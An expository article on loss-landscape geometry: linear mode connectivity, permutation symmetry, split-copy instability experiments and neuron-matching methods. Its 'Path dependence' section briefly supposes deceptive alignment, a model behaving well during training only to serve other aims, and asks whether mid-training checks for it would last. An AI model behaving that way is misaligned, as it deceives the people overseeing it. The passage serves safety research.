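# Linear mode connectivity and permutation symmetry as evidence that training runs reach the same solution

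## What it means for two training runs to end in the same place

Two trained neural networks have linear mode connectivity when every network on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as they do. Researchers use it as a sign that two runs of the same training procedure reached the same solution, even though their weights look unrelated. Part of the difference in weights comes from permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the neurons inside a network leaves its output unchanged. Two runs may therefore have found much the same network with its neurons in a different order. How much either property reveals about what the networks have learned is still an open question. The question matters for AI safety because some proposals for trusting a model depend on knowing how its training went.

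### Training and the loss landscape

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. The simplest kind passes an input through a series of layers. Layer $\ell$ takes a list of numbers $z_\ell$ and computes $z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$, where the matrix $W_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ (the biases) contain the layer's weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Each entry of the result, together with the weights used to compute it, is called a neuron or unit. A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

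A loss function grades the network. In the standard set-up, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2020) review in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, there are $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a right answer $y_i$, and the loss is the average penalty for wrong answers:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)).$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights and $f_\theta$ is the function they define. The penalty $\ell$ might be the squared difference between the two answers.

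Training lowers the loss in small steps. A program draws random initial weights, then repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly the other way. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, and often the training images are also randomly distorted. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes these choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds use the same procedure with different random choices.

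Every setting of a network's weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The small image classifier ResNet-20 has 274,000 weights, and the version of the older VGG-16 used in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) has 14.7 million. The loss landscape is the surface whose height at each point is the loss there. A local minimum is a point with nothing lower in its immediate neighbourhood, and a global minimum is a lowest point in the whole landscape. A training run moves mostly downhill, and the point where it stops is its endpoint. Papers also call endpoints modes, minima or solutions, although training rarely stops exactly at a minimum.

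Training runs that start from different initial weights end at weights with little visible in common. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They found that the weight vectors of separate runs were essentially orthogonal, as two random directions in a large space would be, and that the networks' predictions differed too. Two runs can compute noticeably different functions even when their accuracy matches. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) independently trained 164-layer networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The networks classified about 78.5% of the test images correctly, yet two of them gave different answers on 19.97% of the images.

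### Barriers on the straight line

One way to compare two endpoints $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ is to walk from one to the other. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $(1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B$ is itself a set of weights, so it defines a network whose loss one can measure. The loss barrier is the largest rise along the way:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big).$$

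*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) defines the barrier between two networks of about equal loss as the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average of the two networks' losses. Frankle and colleagues use classification error instead of loss, test 30 evenly spaced points on the line, and count a rise of less than 2% as no barrier, to allow for noise. Other papers subtract a weighted average of the two networks' losses, with the same weights used to mix the networks at each point. The two versions agree when the networks have equal loss.

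Two networks are mode connected if some path between them has a barrier of about zero, and linearly mode connected if the straight path does. Here, a basin is a region of weight space in which any two trained networks are linearly mode connected.

The straight line is a strict test because the endpoints determine it, which leaves no room to search for a better path. Networks that start from different initial weights usually fail it badly. Garipov and colleagues measured a test error of 90% halfway between two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For the Wide ResNet, a more modern design, the worst error on the line was 66%.

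### Curved paths

In 2018 two groups independently found that a path that bends can connect two trained networks without the rise in loss found along a straight line. Garipov and colleagues used a path of two straight segments with a movable corner. At each step, their program picked a random point on the path, computed the loss of the network there, and moved the corner to lower that loss. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished path between two independently initialised networks trained on CIFAR-100.

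In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) adapted a method from molecular physics to find low-loss paths between trained networks. They placed a chain of points between the two endpoints, used the gradient to move each point perpendicular to the path toward lower loss, and added points wherever the loss still rose between neighbours. In their deep networks, test error rose along the path by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100. They suggested that minima are better seen as points in one connected region of low loss than as the bottoms of separate valleys.

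If that is right, though, a curved path between two networks is poor evidence that they have anything special in common, since almost any other pair would have one too. By 2019 Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between all the networks they examined. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) went further and reported multi-dimensional volumes of low loss that join many independently trained networks at once.

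Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) report in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script restricted it to networks that were already near each other. When they reran the elastic-band method four times, the peak training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3, and a well-trained one about 0.01. Their own method moves one layer at a time a short way towards the other network and retrains briefly after each move. For three architectures, they repeated the search at least ten times with new pairs of networks, and the training loss always stayed below 0.1. The method also connected networks trained with different learning rates and different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small.

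The 2018 claim now has better evidence than it did then. Tian and colleagues hypothesize that a low-loss path may exist between any two endpoints of SGD, though they note that no theory yet establishes this. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since found curved low-loss paths between independently trained image generators and between models that match images with captions. As support for the hypothesis grows, finding a curved path between two particular models tells us less about that pair.

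The curved path between two independently trained networks passes through different functions with similar scores. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint and a network further along the curve. From about four tenths of the way, this pair did as well as an average of the two endpoints, which means that the network on the curve already made different enough mistakes for averaging to help. Curved paths even join image classifiers that rely on different cues.

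### Reordered neurons

The straight line can mislead in the opposite direction, by crossing a high barrier between two networks that compute exactly the same thing. The reason is that the order of the neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) is arbitrary, as Hecht-Nielsen noted in 1990. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column, which puts a list into a new order. To reorder the neurons of layer $\ell$, set

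$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1} P^\top.$$

The equations for $W'_\ell$ and $b'_\ell$ shuffle the neurons together with their incoming weights, and the equation for $W'_{\ell+1}$ shuffles the outgoing weights to match. Because $\sigma$ applies the same function to every entry, $\sigma(PW_\ell z_\ell + Pb_\ell) = P\,\sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell)$. The next layer multiplies this by $W_{\ell+1}P^\top$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, the shuffle cancels and the output is unchanged for every input.

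A layer of $d$ neurons has $d!$ possible orders. Ainsworth and colleagues count about $10^{3498}$ equivalent arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 neurons. Nothing makes training runs with independent random starts settle on the same order. *REPAIR* (2022), a paper about averaging the weights of networks, points out that even two runs that learned identical neurons in every layer could have them in different positions.

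A small network shows how much damage this does. It has one input $x$, two ReLU units, one output and no biases, and its task is to return $x$. Unit 1 has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and unit 2 has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$. Unit 1 produces the output when $x$ is positive, and unit 2 produces it when $x$ is negative. A second network is a copy of the first with the two units swapped.

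| Network | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | Output | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | $x$ | 0 |
| Swapped copy | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | $x$ | 0 |
| Midpoint | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 |

At position $\lambda$ on the line between them, both weights of unit 1 equal $1-2\lambda$ and both weights of unit 2 equal $-(1-2\lambda)$, so the output is $(1-2\lambda)^2 x$. If $x$ is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the average of $x^2$ is 1/3 and the squared loss is $\tfrac{1}{3}\big(1-(1-2\lambda)^2\big)^2$. The loss is 3/16 a quarter of the way along and 1/3 at the midpoint, where each weight averages with its opposite to 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. Undoing the swap makes the two copies identical, so the line between them shrinks to a point and the barrier disappears.

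The loss barrier in this example came entirely from the order in which the hidden units were numbered. When two networks come from separate training runs, nobody knows the right reordering in advance, so matching algorithms search for it.

Other changes to a network's weights besides reordering units also leave its function unchanged, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue them in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. With ReLU units, you can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. In the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, you can apply any invertible matrix to one set of weights and compensate in another. These changes produce barriers too. In the two-unit network, multiplying both incoming weights by 4 and dividing both outgoing weights by 4 leaves the function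 as $x$. Halfway between the original and rescaled versions, however, the output is $1.5625x$ and the loss is about 0.105, a barrier that reordering the units cannot remove.

The same small network helps explain why curved paths are so easy to find. If we add a spare third unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 0, we can gradually move unit 1's outgoing weight of 1 to the spare while the output remains $x$. Unit 1 then contributes nothing, so its incoming weight can move to −1 without changing the output. Unit 1 can now gradually take over from unit 2, which is then free to take over from the spare in the same way. Units 1 and 2 have now swapped places, and the loss has stayed at zero throughout. Draxler and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind for a small classifier, and suggest that spare capacity is why barriers vanish in large networks. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape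 in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version. If a network of the smallest sufficient width reaches zero loss only at isolated points, all of them reorderings of one another, then adding one neuron to each layer is enough to join those points into a single connected set.

### Three readings of "the same endpoint"

Two training runs can reach the same endpoint in at least three senses, and much of the difficulty in interpreting the experiments comes from confusing these senses.

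In the strictest sense, two runs end in the same place if they reach the *same weights up to symmetry*, meaning that one set of weights can be turned into the other by a change that preserves the network's function, such as reordering the hidden units. Two such networks agree on every input, so the two CIFAR-100 networks that disagreed on a fifth of the test images fail this standard.

In a looser sense, two runs end in the same place if they reach the same *basin*, meaning that the loss has no barrier along the straight line between their endpoints, perhaps only after permuting one network's units to match the other's. This criterion covers only the data used to compute the loss, so the two networks may behave differently on other inputs.

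The most important meaning for predicting behaviour is *same mechanism*, where both networks get from input to answer in the same way. Networks that use different methods may have equally low loss on ordinary test data, so experimenters test for a shared mechanism with diagnostic data, which are inputs built so that different methods give different answers.

Two networks whose weights are equal up to symmetry have the same mechanism, at least when the symmetry is a reordering, which only relabels the parts. Networks with the same mechanism need not share a basin. The two-unit network and its swapped copy have the same mechanism, but there is a barrier of 1/3 between them. For the reverse case, allow the network biases and consider a different solution to the same task. Unit 1 has incoming weight 1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 1, unit 2 has all its weights at zero, and the output has a bias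 of −1. This network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-1$, which equals $x$ everywhere between −1 and 1, so its loss is also zero. It uses a different method, with one shifted unit handling both signs, where the original had one unit for each sign. An input of −3 serves as diagnostic data because the original network returns −3 and the new one returns −1.

Yet the loss never exceeds 0.006 on the straight line between these two solutions. That is less than 2% of the loss of a network that always returns 0, and less than a fiftieth of the barrier between the original and its swapped copy. I chose these weights for convenience and did not get them from training, so the question needs experiments.

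### Path dependence

The AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger use "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's final behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a small change to training can alter how the finished model handles unfamiliar inputs, whereas many different training processes lead to the same result if it is low. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is.

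One proposed reason for low path dependence is an abundance of low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions, which divide the task into different internal components. A network that settles early on one solution could then still move to another if a level path connects them. The work on curved paths supports the premise that such paths exist, but it does not establish that training follows them. Gradient descent needs a slope, so on a level path only noise or some slight pressure, such as weight decay, would carry the weights from one end to the other.

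Whether training runs end in the same place matters to anyone who wants to check a model during training. Suppose a developer can test for deceptive alignment (good behaviour that a model adopts in training only to serve other aims) while the model is still fairly simple, but not once it is finished. If path dependence is high, a clean result halfway through and an early correction both have a good chance of lasting. If it is low, a late reorganisation of the network may undo the correction or make the test result out of date.

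Low path dependence, however, is better for consistency between developers. Two companies that follow roughly the same recipe should then get models with similar safety properties. If path dependence is high, they may have to copy each other's procedures very precisely, and a safety result from one company's model may not carry over to the other's.

One commenter on this account cited induction heads as evidence against path dependence, because these components of language models, which help continue repeated patterns, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Another doubted that one answer would cover all training processes, and pointed to reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. That commenter also argued that low path dependence is harder to prove than high path dependence. A single clear difference between two runs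 demonstrates path dependence, but ruling it out requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Since their weights will almost never be identical, the equivalence has to hold at some more abstract level. The two solutions for $y = x$ illustrate the difficulty of testing for equivalence, since no number of inputs between −1 and 1 would distinguish them and they differ only below −1.

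## Copies of one network split early in training

Two independently trained networks differ in their initial weights, the order of their data and usually the order of their neurons, so a barrier between them could have several causes. Copies of a single network that are trained separately start with the same weights and neuron order, so only the randomness in the rest of training can make them diverge. Frankle and colleagues used such copies, in a method they call instability analysis, to find when in training that randomness stops determining which basin a run ends in.

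### The splitting experiment

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random initial weights and train the network for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Finish training both copies, each with its own data order and its own random distortions of the training images.
4. Measure the barrier in classification error between the two endpoints, using 30 points on the straight line.

The result is the network's instability at step $k$. Frankle and colleagues call the network stable if its instability is below 2%, which is about as much as error rose along curved paths in earlier work. For each $k$, they averaged nine results, from three sets of initial weights with three data orders each.

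Copies split at $k=0$ share only their initial weights. For most of the networks, error near the middle of the line between the trained copies rose to about the level of random guessing. The exception was LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose error rose by less than a percentage point.

The barrier disappeared when the split came somewhat later. The table gives the split point at which each network became stable, judged by test error, and how well the network performed at that point. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

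| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at the split | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

The results were the same on training error as on test error for the smaller networks, but not for the two ImageNet networks. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point tested. Since SGD descends the training loss, the claim that a run settles into a basin early has less support for these larger networks than it would if judged by test error alone.

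A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which alone might explain the falling barrier. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after each split and restarted the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the size of each step). Instability was indistinguishable from that in the original runs, so in these two networks the barrier fell because of the state of the weights at the split. They did not run this control on the ImageNet networks, whose splits came much later.

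### Far apart without a barrier

Stable copies still end up a substantial distance apart. When the CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-20 and VGG-16, became stable, their weights were still closer to their initial values than to their final ones. The distance between the finished copies was more than half the distance between a network's initial and final weights. For ResNet-50 it was about a quarter, and for Inception-v3 about half. Frankle and colleagues also compared copies of the CIFAR-10 networks at every epoch. Copies with no barrier between them at the end of training generally had none at any earlier epoch.

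Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, derive an approximation that helps explain how such distant networks can have no barrier. Write $\Delta = \theta_B - \theta_A$ for the displacement between two endpoints, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ for the matrices of second derivatives of the loss there, which record how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If both endpoints are minima, the rise in loss at position $\lambda$ on the line is roughly

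$$B(\lambda) \approx \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\,\Delta^\top\big(\lambda H_A + (1-\lambda)H_B\big)\,\Delta.$$

If the displacement has length $d$ and the loss has curvature $h$ in that direction at both ends, the barrier at the midpoint is $hd^2/8$. A displacement ten times as long gives the same barrier if the curvature is a hundred times smaller, and distance raises the barrier only where the loss curves upward. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the distance, so it could fail badly for networks this far apart, but its estimates for ResNet-20 roughly matched the measured barriers.

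Singh and colleagues also tracked the error along the line between the copies during training. Copies of ResNet-20 that split at initialisation had a wide ridge of high error between them throughout. When the copies split after an epoch or two, a lower ridge appeared within 10 to 20 further epochs and remained to the end. When they split at epoch 15, there was little more than a bump. The researchers compare this to two people descending a mountain in fog, who may come down on opposite sides if they part near the top but will have at most a small ridge between them if they part lower down.

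### What the early phase settles

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the splitting experiment and measured what else changed at the same time. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier fell to about zero for copies split after two to five epochs. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result of step 2,000, which is about epoch five. Fort and colleagues describe the first few epochs as chaotic, because small differences in the data order decide which basin a run ends in.

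To find out how much the network had learned by then, they trained it normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights and continued training. This approximation can only recombine features the network already has. An approximation taken after three or four epochs made at most a third as many errors as one taken at initialisation. But the approximation did not match ordinary training until they took it at epoch 30 to 90 of 200, so useful features were still forming long after the basin was settled.

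These results show strong path dependence before the split and insensitivity to the remaining random choices after it. However, instability analysis compares the copies only with each other, not with the network they came from. Both copies can change a great deal after the split without a barrier forming between them. ResNet-20 made about three times as many errors at step 2,000 as it did when finished, so the results of a safety test run at that step could be out of date by the end of training, regardless of the data order that followed.

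The results also do not show that runs from different initial weights reach the same solution, because the copies in each comparison had the same initial weights. If anything, the splits at $k=0$ suggest the opposite, because the larger networks did not reach the same basin even with identical initial weights.

Frankle and Fort both let the copies receive different noise throughout the rest of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, instead disturbed one copy once and kept everything else identical. They found that changing a single weight near the start is enough to produce a barrier. Reordering the neurons did not remove the barriers, which makes it unlikely that the copies had learned the same thing in a different order. Stability also kept increasing after ordinary training noise stopped producing barriers, so the step at which a network "becomes stable"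 depends on the size of the disturbance.

The training recipe matters too. In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) split networks at initialisation and varied one ingredient at a time. With plain SGD, a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST had a test-error barrier of 0.05%. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, raised this to 2.86% at a high learning rate, and a warm-up period of small initial steps brought it down to 0.23%. The difference was much larger in an eight-layer network without any nonlinear function $\sigma$, where the barrier was 0.06% with SGD and about 74% with Adam. Harder datasets also made barriers larger. There is thus little reason to expect the percentages in the table above, such as 3% or 20%, to carry over to a different recipe.

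The most recent replication bears on whether a run could still leave its region late in training. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) split ResNet-20 and the deeper ResNet-110 at different epochs and measured both loss and curvature along the line between the finished copies. As in earlier experiments, the loss along this line flattened out as the split moved later, but a bump in curvature remained at some later splits where the bump in loss had disappeared.

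Curvature matters because SGD is noisy. In a valley with a level floor along $y$ and walls whose steepness $g(y)$ varies, the loss is $\tfrac12 g(y)x^2$. Noise of strength $T$ pushes the weights up the walls, and the slope pushes them back down. On average this produces a force of $-T\,g'(y)/g(y)$ along the floor, toward where the walls are less steep. A stretch with steeper walls in the middle of a level path therefore acts as a barrier, even though the loss on the path is no higher there.

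Di Carlo and colleagues tested for this force on a curved low-loss path between two independently trained networks. They placed a network partway along the path and let SGD move the network only along it. The network moved back to the nearer end, even where this slightly increased the loss, and moved faster with smaller batches or a higher learning rate, both of which make training noisier. This weakens the proposal that a run can wander from one solution to another along level paths, at least when noise moves it. They did not run this test on the straight line between split copies, where their only evidence for the force is the bump in curvature.

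### Whether copies in one basin compute alike

Frankle and colleagues counted the images that two finished copies classified differently. For unpruned networks, the count was about the same whether the split came before or after the point of stability, and they saw no relationship between the count and stability. Fort and colleagues divided the rate of disagreement by the rate expected if the two networks made unrelated errors, and found that this ratio was lower for copies in the same basin than for copies in different ones. The ratio kept falling as the split moved later, even after the barrier had reached zero. The two papers disagree about how much sharing a basin reduces the differences between copies, but both found clear differences even within a basin.

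In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) estimated how much such copies differ by averaging the predictions of five networks, which improves accuracy only if the networks make different mistakes. Five independently trained ResNet-20s scored 73.4% on average individually on CIFAR-100 and 78.2% together. When five copies split late enough in training, random mixtures of their weights performed as well as the copies themselves. These copies scored 73.5% individually and 75.9% together. By this measure, copies in one basin had about half the useful variety of independent networks.

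A basin may contain more varied networks than ordinary training reaches. Lion and colleagues also started copies from one split point and trained each partly to imitate a network from a different basin. The copies remained connected and, when combined, reached 77.6%, close to the independent group. They conclude that a single basin can hold much of what several basins provide. But imitation also improved the individual copies, to 75.3%, so combining them added no more than it had before. The result is good evidence that knowledge from other basins can fit into this one, but weaker evidence that the copies had become more varied.

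Networks that start from one pretrained model share much more than a few epochs of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on new tasks, which used chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick drawings. They generally found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies. They did find barriers between networks trained on the same tasks from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights.

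The fine-tuned copies also made more mistakes in common than networks trained from scratch did. On the X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the networks' internal features using a similarity score that is 1 when two layers represent the inputs in the same way. In the first main group of layers, two fine-tuned copies scored 0.82, while two networks trained from scratch scored 0.01. A fine-tuned copy scored only 0.46 against the pretrained network, so the copies had changed in similar ways as well as inheriting the same features. In the last group of layers, the copies scored only 0.16 against each other. Much of the similarity was therefore in the early layers, and two networks with similar features may still use them differently to reach an answer.

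Kwok and colleagues note that fine-tuned language models can fall into separate basins, so fine-tuned copies of one model stay in the same basin less generally than was natural to expect in 2020.

### Sparse subnetworks

Frankle and colleagues developed the splitting experiment partly to explain a puzzle about pruning, the removal of weights from a network. Most of a trained network's weights can often be removed with little loss of accuracy, but the smaller network is usually hard to train from scratch. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a randomly initialised network contains sparse subnetworks that can reach full accuracy when trained on their own. To find them, researchers train the full network, delete its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step $k$, and train again, often over several rounds. Resetting to $k=0$ worked for LeNet but failed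 for the standard ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, which lost between 2.4 and 3.2 percentage points of accuracy.

At the most extreme levels of pruning that could still work, these subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they were stable, meaning that two copies trained with different noise ended in the same basin. Resetting the larger subnetworks to a slightly later step made them both stable and accurate. This took until step 500 for ResNet-20 and epoch 5 for ResNet-50, well before the full networks became stable. Stable copies of the subnetworks also agreed more closely in their predictions, which was not true of the full networks. Copies of the pruned ResNet-20 disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test images when unstable and on about 350 when stable, a larger drop than their improved accuracy can explain. Stability was not sufficient for full accuracy, though, because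 randomly pruned LeNets were nearly stable and still fell short.

A subnetwork found in this way normally works only with the initial weights that produced it. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that the pattern of deleted weights belonged to one basin and that a new random start led to another. They trained a second full network from new initial weights, reordered the first network's neurons to match it as closely as possible, and applied the same reordering to the pattern. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the reordered pattern gave better accuracy from the new start than the original pattern did, but it still needed weights from a little way into training.

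## Independently trained networks after their neurons are reordered

Independently trained networks have their neurons in different orders, unlike copies split from one network. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) conjectured that these differences explain nearly all of the barrier between separate runs. If so, the right reordering would place most runs on the same task in one basin and remove the barriers between them.

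### The single-basin conjecture

Informally, the conjecture is that SGD mostly finds solutions from one set, and that we can reorder the members of this set so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal version asserts that there is a width $h$ such that the following holds for every feedforward network at least that wide. There are a set $S$ of weight settings and a rule $Q$, which picks a reordering for each member of $S$, such that

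$$B\big(Q(\theta_1)\,\theta_1,\ \theta_2\big)\approx 0 \quad\text{for all } \theta_1,\theta_2\in S,$$

and a run of SGD ends in $S$ with high probability.

The conjecture therefore covers only solutions that SGD is likely to reach. Other weight settings may have equally low loss, and the conjecture can hold even if no reordering connects them to these solutions. Failures in narrow networks do not count against it either, since nobody knows how large $h$ is. Entezari and colleagues left out rescaling, the other common symmetry of ReLU networks, because SGD tends to give each neuron one particular scale but is equally likely to produce any order of neurons.

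The formula is stronger than the informal statement because the reordering that $Q$ gives for $\theta_1$ does not depend on $\theta_2$. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that any two networks in $S$ therefore have a barrier-free line to the same reordered network, so a path of two straight segments joins them even if neither is reordered. Most experiments test a weaker version, in which the reordering may depend on both networks, and do not test whether a single reordering would work for many networks at once.

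### The evidence in 2021

Entezari and colleagues proved that two untrained networks with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units and independent random weights can, with high probability, be aligned by reordering the hidden units of one network. Mixing the aligned networks' weights then gives almost the same output as mixing their outputs in the same proportions, with an error of at most about $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$ on a given input. The proof divides the space of possible incoming weights into small cells. If the layer is wide enough, both networks have about the same number of units in each cell, so nearly every unit can be paired with one in the other network that has similar incoming weights.

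The number of cells grows exponentially with $d$, so the guarantee is very weak for realistic inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so shrinking the error bound tenfold would take a layer about $10^{1572}$ times as wide. Later theory covers trained networks, though still small ones. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They found that the barrier left after reordering follows a double-descent curve as the network widens, so adding neurons does not always shrink it.

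The main evidence for the conjecture in 2021 was a comparison by Entezari and colleagues. They made copies of one trained network and randomly shuffled the neurons in each. The conjecture holds for these copies by construction, since undoing the shuffles makes them identical. They then measured the barriers between shuffled copies and between independently trained networks, without reordering any neurons to match. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers were very similar and changed in the same way with width, depth and dataset.

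Ainsworth and colleagues objected that this result would also be consistent with many basins. Shuffling may do so much damage by itself that it hides any further difference between runs. The comparison had almost no power to detect such a difference in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, the barrier in training error between independent networks was about 0.90 for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which is the error rate of random guessing. Shuffled copies had similarly high barriers, but neither set of barriers could have been much higher.

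A direct test requires searching through possible neuron orders. Trying every order is feasible only for a single hidden layer of up to about 16 neurons, and 16 neurons already have $2\times10^{13}$ possible orders. Entezari and colleagues instead used simulated annealing to minimise the training error of the averaged network. This method tries random swaps and keeps those that lower the error, along with some that do not early in the search. It removed the barrier between MNIST networks with one hidden layer and lowered it for shallow networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but it helped little with deeper networks. In MNIST networks 16 neurons wide, the barrier was 0.47 after 10 steps and 0.055 after 50,000, and it was still falling. A search of 50,000 steps took nearly three hours.

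### Three ways to match neurons

*Git Re-Basin* cut the search to seconds or minutes, even for ResNet-50, for which Ainsworth and colleagues counted about $10^{55109}$ equivalent arrangements. They proposed three methods, each using a different criterion for matching neurons.

*Activation matching* pairs neurons that respond alike. A program runs both networks on the same images and records the outputs of each layer's neurons in two tables, $Z^A$ and $Z^B$, with one row per neuron and one column per image. It then looks for the reordering that brings the tables closest together:

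$$\min_P \|Z^A - P Z^B\|^2, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \max_P \big\langle P,\ Z^A (Z^B)^\top\big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean that we multiply corresponding entries of two matrices and add the results. The entry of $Z^A(Z^B)^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is a score for how well neuron $i$ of network A matches neuron $j$ of network B. We pair each neuron in A with one neuron in B so that the total score is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly. Each layer is a separate problem.

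*Weight matching* needs no data. It looks for the reordering $\pi$ that brings the two sets of weights closest together. Reordering does not change the length of a weight vector, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the overlap:

$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\langle W^A_\ell,\ P_\ell W^B_\ell P_{\ell-1}^\top\big\rangle.$$

Here $L$ is the number of weight matrices, and $P_0$ and $P_L$ are identity matrices because the inputs and outputs have a fixed order. The layers can no longer be solved separately, because each weight matrix connects two layers and so the best order for one hidden layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. This makes the problem NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

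Ainsworth and colleagues therefore optimise one layer at a time. If the program holds every other layer fixed, only two terms of the sum involve $P_\ell$, and together they equal $\langle P_\ell, M_\ell\rangle$ with

$$M_\ell = W^A_\ell P_{\ell-1}(W^B_\ell)^\top + (W^A_{\ell+1})^\top P_{\ell+1} W^B_{\ell+1}.$$

The first part of $M_\ell$ compares the neurons' incoming weights and the second compares their outgoing weights. Finding the best $P_\ell$ is then a linear assignment problem. The program solves it for one layer at a time and keeps going through the network until nothing changes. No step can reduce the overlap, so the procedure always stops, but the final arrangement may not be the best one.

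An example from Ainsworth and colleagues, with its small constant set to 0.1, shows one pass. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units and, for positive inputs, roughly return their input:

$$W_1^A = W_1^B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2^B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3^A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad W_3^B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

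Network A carries the signal through the first unit of each layer and outputs $x$. Network B uses the second unit of each layer and outputs $1.1x$. The overlap at the start is 2.31. Suppose the program visits the second hidden layer first, with the first one in its original order. The scores are

$$M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Keeping the order scores $0+0.1=0.1$ and swapping scores $1+0=1$, so the program swaps B's two units. It then visits the first hidden layer, where the scores are

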